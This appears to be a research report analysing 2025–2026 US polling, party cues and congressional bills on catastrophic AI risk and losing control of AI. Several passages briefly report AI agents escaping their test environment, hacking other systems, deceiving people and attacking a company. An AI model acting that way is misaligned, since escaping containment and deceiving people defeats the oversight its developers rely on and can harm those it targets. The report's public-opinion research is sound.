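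A Democratic firm and a Republican firm ran this poll together, so it is unlikely to be slanted towards either party. It is strong evidence that fear of an AI takeover did not start out as a Democratic belief, because Trump's strongest supporters were among the people most likely to have that fear six months before he called it a hoax.

In YouGov's September poll, by contrast, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity was 17 points higher than the share of conservatives. But YouGov compared ideologies rather than parties, and leaving out moderates usually makes a gap look larger. The end of humanity is also a more extreme outcome than AI taking control, and opinion may have changed in the months between the two polls. More than four in ten conservatives were still concerned in the September poll.

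Republicans view AI in general more favourably than Democrats do. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reports that in April 53% of Republicans and 57% of MAGA supporters viewed AI favourably, while 61% of Democrats viewed it unfavourably. If opinions held steady between the two Fox polls, at least 18% of MAGA supporters both liked AI and were very worried that it would take control of humans (61 + 57 − 100 = 18). People can enjoy using a chatbot and still fear what later AI systems will do, as many of the researchers who build chatbots do.

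In Annenberg's summer survey, the parties differed by 5 points on AI's overall effect on the country, a gap within its margin of error of about ±7 points. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found an even smaller gap the previous October, with 48.7% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans calling AI highly risky for society.

The parties disagree more about particular harms. In Annenberg's summer survey, 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to harm environmental protection. The figures for jobs were 66% and 50%. The gap was only 9 points on both privacy and children's safety online. In a September Associated Press poll quoted by Common Dreams, about two-thirds of Democrats and about four in ten Republicans were highly concerned about AI's effects on the environment.

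The environment was a partisan issue long before AI. Democrats who already worry about power stations and water supplies can extend that worry to data centres, and Republicans who doubted those fears can doubt this one too. Few people already had partisan views about AI escaping human control, which may be why the gaps between the parties are smaller on that subject and neither party is always the more worried one.

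Two more September polls show how common the fear is nationwide. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. CBS News concluded that views on AI do not closely follow age or party.

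### Pace

AP-NORC found that Democrats were 22 percentage points more likely than Republicans to say AI is developing too fast, a gap too large to be explained by the margin of error. Yet about eight in ten people in both parties said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. This suggests that Republicans' lower concern about speed does not come from dismissing the risk of losing control.

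A more likely explanation is that people's answers to the question about speed also depend on how much they value what speed might bring. In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate economic growth and competition with China as highly important. Two people who fear an AI accident equally could still disagree about the pace if one of them fears a Chinese lead even more.

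People who say AI is moving "too fast" may be worried about their jobs rather than catastrophe. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving lorries, though he also mentioned the killer robots of *The Terminator*. In Annenberg's spring survey, half of the employed Democrats and 32% of the employed Republicans worried that AI would cost them their jobs or some of their hours. Some of the partisan gap on pace may therefore come from fear of unemployment.

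When YouGov asked a similar question at the end of May, the parties differed by only 5 points, which could be chance in a poll of ordinary size. YouGov and AP-NORC use different panels and answer options, so the difference between their results is weak evidence about when, or whether, the parties moved apart.

The answers a poll offers also affect how radical the public seems. Politico offered a choice between a pause and continued development, and 48% of all adults chose the pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Many people who choose a pause over continued development may want something in between.

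### Regulation

Annenberg's spring survey found that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Annenberg research analyst Shawn Patterson said "the demand for regulation is not a partisan issue", because majorities of both parties wanted more regulation. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) had likewise described the parties as "of one mind" when 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported strict regulation.

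These descriptions use "not partisan" to mean that most people in each party are on the same side. By that standard, an issue that 95% of one party and 51% of the other supported would not be partisan. Majorities help a legislator judge whether a bill would anger the party's voters, but the gap between the parties is a better measure of whether party affects opinion. Annenberg found a gap of 24 points in the spring and 22 in the summer.

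The other answers to Annenberg's question help explain the gap. In the summer, Republicans were hardly more likely than Democrats to think the government had done *too much* (9% to 8%), but they were much more likely to think it had done about the right amount (31% to 12%). With a Republican in the White House, people answering this question are partly grading the president. Some Republicans who would like tougher rules may not want to criticise Trump for lacking them, and some Democrats may welcome the chance to do so. The survey can't separate loyalty from real satisfaction with the rules, but it gives little support to the idea that Republican voters want AI left alone.

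Quinnipiac asked whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development, rather than asking people to judge the government's record. Only 9% of adults opposed requiring the standards. If Republicans made up about 30% of the sample, as they did in the CBS News/YouGov poll, at most about 30% of Republicans could have opposed the requirement, even if every opponent was a Republican. On the survival question, 25% of adults were unconcerned, so the parties could differ much more.

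The AI Policy Institute calls the partisan differences in its own poll negligible. Republicans and Democrats overwhelmingly agreed that the most powerful AI should have an off switch and that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show it is controllable. The poll's results on control are broadly consistent with AP-NORC's, but there are several reasons for caution.

AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) includes only 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans, so the 5-point gap between them on the off-switch question has a margin of error of about ±7 points after weighting. The results are consistent with both no gap and a 12-point gap.

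The wording also encouraged agreement. Hardly anyone would defend an AI that nobody can turn off, and the question mentioned no tradeoff. Another statement combined two claims, that the risk of losing control is serious and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. A respondent who accepted the danger but distrusted Congress had no good way to answer.

The institute's volunteers may not resemble the wider public. Their answers show the opposite age pattern from two other surveys, although the questions differed. The institute found that 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. AP-NORC found more concern among the young than the old, and in Annenberg's summer survey 47% of people under 30 expected a negative impact, compared with 30% of those over 65.

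The institute's results are more informative about which remedies each party prefers. Republicans were 11 points more likely than Democrats to support export controls on AI and 9 points more likely to support government testing of the most capable models for national security. Democrats were 6 points more likely both to want the government rather than companies to lead on safety standards and to support coordination with allies. Chance could account for most of these gaps, particularly since the institute tested 15 measures and some would show gaps this large by luck. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if both parties saw a danger and each preferred remedies that fit its own politics.

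In the poll, 63% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans would ban a local data centre if the only alternative was one with no AI rules. When the choice was between data centres with AI safeguards and those without, 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans chose the ones with safeguards. The size of the partisan gap can therefore depend on which options a poll offers.

### Trust in the parties

In Fox's April poll of 1,001 registered voters, 51% said Democrats would handle AI better and 46% said Republicans would. That 5-point lead is too small to show a clear advantage. Its margin of error is about ±6 points, roughly twice the margin for either party's share, because a point gained by one party is usually lost by the other. AP-NORC also found in September that few Americans thought either party had an edge on AI, although 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it.

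An even result overall can occur when similar numbers of Republicans and Democrats choose their own party. In the Fox poll, 84% of Republicans chose their own party and 13% chose the Democrats. Republican voters may therefore share much of the Democrats' worry without wanting Democrats to deal with it. The Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) similarly reported that the two groups were equally concerned about AI but differed greatly in how much they trusted the United States to regulate it.

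When Annenberg's spring survey asked about AI regulation by naming politicians, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Harris would have done a better job than Trump. Annenberg calls AI less polarised than other issues because this 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight it tested. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. In each party, 22% thought Harris and Trump would have done about the same on AI, compared with 6% or 7% on immigration.

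That comparison is fair, but the 65-point gap is still roughly three times the one on whether the government had done enough. Most of these respondents had probably never heard a detailed AI policy from Harris, so their answers must largely reflect what they already thought of the two politicians. The result is mainly useful as a warning that naming a leader in a poll can make an issue look bitterly partisan even when people's opinions on it are not.

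### How firmly people hold these views

Americans' expectations about AI's effects differ more by how much they use it than by party. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. That 25-point gap is five times the gap between the parties. Using AI may reassure people, or people who dislike it may avoid it.

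Among independents, 46% expected AI's impact to be negative, a larger share than in either party, whereas on partisan issues they usually fall between Democrats and Republicans, as they did on whether the government had regulated too little. The 46% figure has a margin of error of about ±10 points because the poll included only 157 independents, but Fox's April poll similarly found independents slightly more likely than Democrats to view AI unfavourably.

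Many people who tell pollsters that AI may kill everyone do not treat it as an urgent political issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine *The Argument* ran from 29 May to 3 June. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but left AI off their list, so only about 2% thought it likely and listed AI.

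Those who left it off may think nothing can be done, or that the danger is distant, or they may not have meant their answer very seriously. Jain argues that the danger remains theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. This poll was taken before the summer's incidents and warnings, so AI may have mattered more to voters by November.

Individual opinions were already changing a good deal. Annenberg questioned most of the same people in spring and summer, and the correlation between their two answers about AI's impact on the country was 0.64. The first answer therefore accounted for only about 41% of the variation in the second, though some of the difference comes from people filling in surveys carelessly. The overall share expecting a negative impact fell only from 42% to 39%, because people had moved in both directions.

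## Are the parties moving apart, and do their leaders' words cause it?

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023, 70% of people who had voted for Trump in 2020 agreed that AI could threaten humanity, compared with 60% of those who had voted for Biden (Daily Maverick, 2023). The poll surveyed 4,415 adults from 9 to 15 May, according to Gizmodo's *70% of Trump Voters Think AI Threatens Humanity, Poll Finds*, about two weeks before the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. Evangelical Christians, who mostly vote Republican, were also more likely than non-evangelical Christians to strongly agree that AI can be dangerous for society (32% compared with 24%), according to Business Insider.

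To show a trend, a pollster has to repeat a question in the same words. In September 2026, 61% of Trump voters told Politico that they saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, 9 points below the 70% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. But Reuters/Ipsos asked people whether they agreed with a statement, while Politico offered them a scale of risk, so the difference could come entirely from the wording.

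### What the repeated questions show

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The table uses figures from Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), which counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it. The gap is again the Democratic share minus the Republican share.

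| Year | Republicans more concerned than excited | Democrats more concerned than excited | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | −14 |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | −14 |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | −13 |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | −9 |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | +1 |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | +7 |

The parties have switched places on which is more concerned, but the gap between them was half as large in 2026 as in 2021. It has been widening only since 2025. The largest change in the table was between 2022 and 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out, when concern rose by similar amounts in both parties, 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats.

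Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025. If its other surveys were about as large, and the design effect was similar to Annenberg's, changes in the gap between the parties from one survey to another have a margin of error of about ±5 points. The 20-point swing since 2023 is far larger than that, but the 6-point change from 2025 to 2026 is only just outside the margin.

Someone who tells Pew they are concerned about AI in daily life may be thinking of homework or customer service. YouGov has asked a question much closer to existential risk: how concerned people are about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In November 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned (YouGov, 2023). By September 2026, YouGov found that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were.

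This is also a 20-point swing, from −3 to +17. In Pew's surveys, Democrats became 10 points more concerned and Republicans 10 points less, but on extinction almost all of the change came from liberals. Conservatives were about as worried in 2026 as they had been three years earlier. The question mixes likelihood with concern, since someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may still be very concerned about it. That makes the 61% hard to interpret, but it doesn't explain the rise well.

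Democrats have also changed more than Republicans on narrower worries, such as jobs and the environment. Pew found that the share of Democrats who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 58% in 2024 to 75% in 2026, while the Republican share barely changed, from 70% to 68%. The share of Democrats highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment rose from about half to about two-thirds in a year, according to the Associated Press poll that Common Dreams quotes. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* reports a 13-point difference between the parties in what seems to be the 2025 round of the same poll. By September 2026 the difference was about 27 points.

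Some surveys find little or no partisan gap. In October 2025 data, Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI, and that all the personal traits it tested combined explained only 8% of the variation in concern. In July 2026, the University of Wisconsin–Madison found that 84.2% of Republicans and 85.2% of Democrats considered AI at least somewhat risky for society.

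These results are easier to reconcile with Pew's than they look, because there is little room for a gap when five out of six people in both parties give the same answer. The parties differ more in how strongly they worry than in whether they worry. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 78% of Republicans and 89% of Democrats said they were at least somewhat concerned about AI, a gap of 11 points. But 28% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats were *very* concerned, a gap of 21 points.

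Republicans and Democrats disagreed about regulating AI before Democrats became the more worried party. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023, when Republican voters were more concerned about AI than Democratic voters. Republican local officials were already significantly less supportive than Democratic ones of government regulation of AI, including rules to make sure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair. Their lower support therefore can't be a result of Republican voters becoming less worried.

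### Three explanations

People may be following party cues, they may worry more about a powerful technology when the other party governs, or they may be reacting to the AI industry's alliance with Trump.

The best-known account of party cues is *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), by the political scientist John Zaller. He argues that most people don't carry a settled opinion on most issues. They carry a jumble of half-remembered arguments, and when a pollster calls, they answer from whichever ones come to mind. Political leaders supply many of these arguments, so a leader changes opinion by changing the mix. For that to happen, a person has to receive the message and then accept it:

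P(message changes opinion) = P(person receives it) × P(person accepts it after receiving it)

Suppose a Republican leader calls a danger imaginary. To use invented numbers, a Republican who follows politics closely has a 90% chance of hearing this and a 60% chance of accepting it if they hear it, so the message has a 54% chance of persuading them. A Republican who ignores politics has only a 20% chance of hearing it but might have an 80% chance of accepting it if they do, so it has a 16% chance of persuading them. A Democrat who follows politics will hear it and almost certainly reject it.

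Zaller's account therefore predicts that when leaders divide, the most attentive members of each party move apart first. His main example is Vietnam. In 1964 leaders of both parties mostly backed the war, and among both liberals and conservatives, attentive people were more likely to support it than inattentive people. By 1970 leaders had split, and attentive liberals had turned against the war while attentive conservatives mostly had not.

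Pew's figures broadly fit this pattern. Concern rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026 among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, but it did not change significantly among moderates in either party. Liberals and conservatives usually follow politics more closely than moderates do. Leaders also gave them cues to follow. Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety in January 2025, and the next month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

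But cues from Democratic leaders explain Democratic voters' views less well. Obama advised his party to put AI at the centre of its agenda in September 2026, three months after Pew had found Democrats more worried than Republicans. If Democratic voters were responding to leaders before then, they may mostly have been rejecting what Trump and Vance favoured.

People may worry more about AI when the other party governs, even without any message from their leaders. A Democrat who trusted Biden's officials to keep AI companies in check may not trust Trump's, even if their view of the technology hasn't changed. In a March 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. For the European Union, the figures were 33% and 54%, so more Democrats trusted the EU than their own government.

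If this explanation is right, the gap should change suddenly when the presidency changes hands. Pew found that it moved by 10 points between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, more than in any other year. The movement should also mostly stop once the new government is in place, yet Democrats became another 5 points more concerned by June 2026. Pew's series covers only one change of president. A Democratic victory in 2028 would be a much better test, because Republicans should then become the more concerned party again.

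If people are instead reacting to the industry's alliance with Trump, the partisan gap should be wide for companies close to him and narrow for companies that have fallen out with him. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of companies' reputations, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. It was 1 point for Anthropic, which had angered the administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

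That is good evidence that politics affects how people see particular AI companies. If Democrats had just come to dislike AI more, Anthropic's reputation among them should have suffered too. But people's opinion of a company doesn't show how dangerous they think its product is, and a person can admire Anthropic because it says AI is dangerous. The alliance also hasn't made Republicans steadily more trusting of AI. Gallup (2026) found that they were still the most trusting political group, but their trust fell from 41% to 35% in a year, the largest decline of any group.

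All three explanations predict that the parties would change places at about the time they did, because Trump's return to office changed the party cues, the government and the industry's political alliances within a few weeks. An alliance between a president and an industry is also itself a party cue. The evidence on companies favours the alliance explanation for reputations, but these data series can't show how much of the change in *fear* each explanation accounts for.

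Part of the change may come from people switching parties without changing their minds about AI. In Pew's 2024 survey, 46% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans were concerned. Suppose each party had 100 people, and ten unconcerned Democrats became Republicans, perhaps because they like Trump's friendliness to technology. Concern would rise to 46 out of 90 Democrats, or 51%, and fall to 55 out of 110 Republicans, or 50%. Those percentages match Pew's 2025 figures.

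Ten per cent of a party's members will not change parties over AI in a single year, so such switching can explain only a small part of the real shift in the parties' views. Pew could measure how much, because it draws its samples from a standing panel and could compare the same people's answers from different years.

### The comparison with climate change

People who fear that AI will become a partisan issue usually have climate change in mind. In *A Widening Gap* (2008), the sociologists Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright used Gallup polls to trace how the parties divided over it. In the late 1990s, about half of each party thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, compared with about four in ten Republicans.

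Democrats moved further than Republicans, as they did on AI and extinction. A large gap can open when one party takes up a belief and the other does not, even if few people abandon it.

The political psychologist Jon Krosnick and two colleagues measured an early stage of the parties' split over climate change by surveying Americans before and after the Clinton administration's autumn 1997 campaign for the Kyoto climate treaty. Opinion in the country as a whole hardly changed, but strong Democrats and strong Republicans moved apart, so a partisan reaction can occur even when the national figure stays the same.

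On climate change, Republican voters may have reacted more to Democrats than to their own leaders. In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula found that decades of news coverage carried many more messages about climate change from Democratic politicians than from Republican sceptics. They also found evidence that the Democratic messages helped make Republican voters more sceptical. If the same happens with AI, Obama's and Harris's support for the warnings could raise Republican doubts as much as Trump's posts do.

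Trump's comparison of AI warnings to climate warnings may be an effective partisan cue. In Zaller's account, people resist a message only if they know enough to see that it conflicts with their side's views. A Republican who hears that AI agents attacked a company has no particular reason to think of this as a Democratic claim, unless they have also heard that AI warnings come from the "same people" who invented global warming.

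AI may divide the parties less than climate change has, for three reasons. Republicans were at first the more worried party, and conservatives are still worried about extinction. Oil companies spent years telling the public that the danger from climate change was uncertain, while the heads of several AI companies have said publicly that the danger from AI is real. And an AI incident can be sudden and easy to describe, whereas warming is gradual and people can attribute a hot summer to ordinary weather. But half of Republicans accepted global warming in the 1990s, when few people saw it as partisan, so conservatives' current worry about AI may not last.

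### What happens when the messenger changes

Experiments can test the effect of a cue directly. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some randomly chosen respondents that Trump supported the liberal position on a policy, told others that he supported the conservative one, and gave the rest no cue. They could do this because Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on many policies. Hearing that Trump held the liberal position made Republicans roughly 15 percentage points more likely to support it. Strong Republicans and people who knew little about politics were especially likely to follow him.

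This is strong evidence that Trump can move Republican opinion in either direction. But the policies were ones like the minimum wage, on which a voter may reasonably defer to a trusted politician. Party loyalty may have less effect on voters' factual beliefs, such as whether a machine could escape its developers.

People also still respond to evidence when they hear a leader's cue. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand (2023) gave 4,531 Americans arguments about 24 policy issues, and sometimes also told them that their own party's leader, Trump or Biden, took the opposite side. The leaders' positions influenced people, often more than the arguments did, but the arguments were about as persuasive with the opposing cue as without it. If the same is true of AI, Trump's use of the word "hoax" would lower Republicans' worry, but an account of the Hugging Face attack would still raise it by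 about as much as it would have without the cue.

Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, ran a similar but far less rigorous study about AI itself in 2026. It held focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial to show how they felt as they listened to a script. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August.

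The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a plain account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment, hacked others and deceived people. Most participants had never heard of the attack. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says participants no longer dismissed the future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

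The July result came seven weeks before Trump's posts. Conservatives in these groups already discounted what AI executives said about the danger, even though one of the three executives was Musk, a major Republican donor. So Trump's posts didn't cause their doubt, which may have been about executives rather than about AI.

Engagious gives no number of participants and no size for the effect. It also made other changes between the rounds, adding an admission to the August script that AI risk sounds like science fiction and replacing an argument that AI makes people stupider with one that it dehumanises them. Each round used a different script on a different date, with no randomly chosen comparison group, so the improvement could have come from any of these changes or from the news. The tests suggest the hypothesis that an incident persuades conservatives better than a famous name does, but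 it still needs a proper test.

In July, participants in the groups also supported six policies, such as an emergency "kill switch" and mandatory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives accepted specific rules more readily than "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if the United States restrained itself, and most of these men wanted a binding international agreement. These responses fit the claim that the parties argue mainly about remedies, but they also show that the wording of a remedy can matter a great deal.

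An hour of argument can shift people's estimates of AI risk, as it did at a Harvard event with Nate Soares in March 2026. Soares gave a 13-minute talk, Greg Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience then asked questions. Kestin and Soares found that among the 89 people who answered anonymous surveys both before and after, the mean estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 who changed their answers, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

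The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject moved most, raising their estimates by 12 points on average. The 10 who called themselves experts lowered theirs by 4 points, a change that could easily be due to chance. If the result holds more widely, it helps explain Zaller's attentive partisans, since people who have already heard the arguments are less likely to be swayed by hearing them again.

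The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether a different talk, or merely answering the same question twice, would have had a similar effect. About half the audience of 180 didn't complete both surveys, and people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel some pressure to agree. Most importantly, Kestin and Soares did not record party, so we can't tell whether Republicans would have reacted differently.

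### Did Trump's posts change anyone's mind?

Polls taken after 14 September 2026 found large gaps between the parties. From 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported an October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in which 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction.

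The 24-point gap in YouGov's poll can't simply be blamed on Trump. Quinnipiac had already found a 21-point gap in the share who were very concerned in March, six months before his posts. The two polls asked different questions, so the 3-point difference doesn't show that the gap grew. A smaller gap on extinction also predated the posts. In March, YouGov found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, though the question didn't specify AI.

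It is harder to find a poll that asked the same question before and after the posts. Quinnipiac University asked in March and late September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The share expecting more harm went from 55% to 53%, so the national figure barely changed over a summer of incidents, warnings and presidential posts. But as the Kyoto study showed, the total can hold steady while the parties move in opposite directions. YouGov's extinction question can't settle the matter either, because its previous results by ideology were from 2023.

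Questions about the pace of AI come closest to a before-and-after comparison by party. YouGov found in July that 68% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In late September the AP-NORC poll found 76% and 54% saying it was developing too fast. Social scientists often estimate an effect from such figures by subtracting one group's change from the other's, a method called difference-in-differences:

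(54 − 56) − (76 − 68) = −10

On this calculation, Republicans became 10 points less worried relative to Democrats. But Republican worry changed by only 2 points, well within the margin of error, and the other 8 points came from an increase among Democrats. The method assumes that the change among Democrats shows how Republicans would have changed without Trump's posts. That assumption fails here because Democrats heard about the posts too and may have reacted against them. They had also just heard from Coxon, Obama and Clinton. The two pollsters used different wording and panels, which alone could produce a difference of several points.

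YouGov's polls also provide weak evidence that any Republican decline came earlier. The share of Republicans who thought AI was advancing too quickly fell from 66% at the end of May to 56% in July. That change is only slightly larger than chance could produce, but it happened two months before Trump called anything an AI hoax.

*Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, found that 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's job performance but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy, while 18% disapproved and 42% weren't sure. Asked what they prioritised in AI, 73% of Republicans chose safety, close to the 80% of Democrats who did, while 18% of Republicans chose innovation and 10% weren't sure.

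The 42% who weren't sure are the most informative group for testing whether voters take cues from their party. Many of them had probably not heard about the posts after only one or two days, or had not yet connected them with a policy. A Republican donor quoted in The Daily Beast's *MAGA Donors Turn on Trump Over Key Issue* thought "voters aren't focused on AI beyond data centers". The cue was also mixed, since Trump was calling AI's worst dangers imaginary but within days announced an "AI Force" and an "AI Czar" to oversee it. These figures are evidence against an immediate effect, but they can't rule out a slow one.

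The posts appeared partway through the three days of interviews for Politico's poll. If Politico kept the time of each interview, someone could compare Trump voters who answered before the posts with those who answered after. With about 300 people in each group, though, the margin of error would be around ±10 points, so only a very large effect would show. People who answer on the first day may also differ from those who answer on the third.

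Two better designs would complement each other. The first is to question the same people again. Annenberg had interviewed most of its respondents in both spring and summer, so a third round in the autumn would show which of them changed their minds after the posts. It would also remove the problem of people switching parties. It would not separate the effect of Trump's words from that of other news that month.

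An experiment would show whether leaders' words change their voters' views. A pollster could give Republicans the same short account of the Hugging Face attack and randomly assign them to three groups. One would also read Trump's "hoax" statement, another would read a warning from Steve Bannon, and the third would read nothing more. Any difference between the groups beyond chance would be the effect of the added statement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect, the pollster would need about 1,600 Republicans in each group, several times as many as most of these polls contained. Many Republicans in all three groups will already have heard Trump call the danger a hoax, so the experiment would probably underestimate the original effect of his words.

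## Do elected politicians divide by party over catastrophic AI risk?

Members of both parties in Congress sponsored bills to address catastrophic AI risk in 2026. Some of the sharpest disagreement over whether to legislate was between President Trump and senior Republicans. Democrats generally support regulation more than Republicans do, and the most drastic proposal came from the left. But a politician's vote on an AI law is weak evidence of how dangerous that politician thinks AI is.

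### Two votes on one clause

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214, with no Democrat in favor. One section would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. The vote is weak evidence that Republicans wanted AI left alone, because the bill was mostly about taxes, health care and immigration. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for it, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the AI section and would have opposed the bill because of it.

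On 1 July 2025 senators voted separately on the clause banning state AI laws and removed it, 99 to 1. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed the amendment, and only Thom Tillis, another Republican, voted against it. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the ban, voted to remove it once he had clearly lost.

The 99–1 vote doesn't measure fear of AI either. Blackburn wanted to protect children and her state's musicians, and the 17 Republican governors who had written to oppose the clause wanted to keep their states' powers. They could oppose it for these reasons without having a view on whether humans could lose control of AI.

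A simple rule shows how votes and beliefs can come apart. A legislator who judges a safety bill purely on its merits should support it if

chance of catastrophe × share of the risk the bill removes × value of avoiding the catastrophe > cost of the bill

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two senators both put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, the value of avoiding it at 1,000 and the cost of the bill at 5. One expects federal audits to remove a fifth of the risk, which makes the bill worth 0.05 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 10. The other expects them to remove a fiftieth, which makes it worth 1. The first votes for the bill and the second votes against it, although they agree about the danger. If most members of one party trust federal agencies and most members of the other don't, the vote splits along party lines.

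### The bills in Congress

The table lists the main federal proposals. None had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Republicans | Democrats and independents | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley | Blumenthal | Require federal testing of advanced AI before release | Introduced September 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte, Franklin, Houchin | Trahan, Peters, Subramanyam | Require audits and incident reports from the largest developers | Introduced 23 July 2026 |
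| AI Kill Switch Act | Moran | Lieu | Make developers keep a way to shut down advanced systems | Introduced 23 July 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | None at its announcement | Sanders, Casar | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development | Announced 3 September 2026 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Lawler | Gottheimer | Set federal guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents | Announced 9 September 2026 |
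| Senate talks | Thune, Cruz | Klobuchar | Require developers to take reasonable care to prevent harm | Stalled by 29 September 2026 |

The FRONTIER Act, written by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, is the most detailed of the bipartisan House bills. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), a new under secretary of commerce would license independent organisations to assess AI companies. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The auditors would not be government staff, although the Los Angeles Times described the bill as putting "independent government auditors" in AI laboratories. A separate bill, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would create the federal kill switch that the newspaper attributed to the FRONTIER Act.

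Sponsors from both parties spoke about the danger in similar terms. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, who pointed to the AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire". Obernolte said the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk.

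"Catastrophic" can cover much smaller disasters in a bill than in the researchers' warnings, though. An earlier draft, released in June, set the threshold at more than 50 people killed or badly hurt, or property losses above $1 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The draft covered loss of control, since its listed causes included harmful autonomous action without meaningful human oversight, but a legislator could support it while thinking the idea of AI causing human extinction is absurd.

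The June draft also divided Democrats. Several had joined Republicans in supporting it, but the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes. Scott Peters, a Democrat who had backed the draft, said advice from researchers and campaigners had since improved the bill.

John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, was negotiating with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that they were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The auditors would come from the government, unlike under the FRONTIER Act. The senators were also discussing a role for the federal courts when the government wanted to block a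 model's release.

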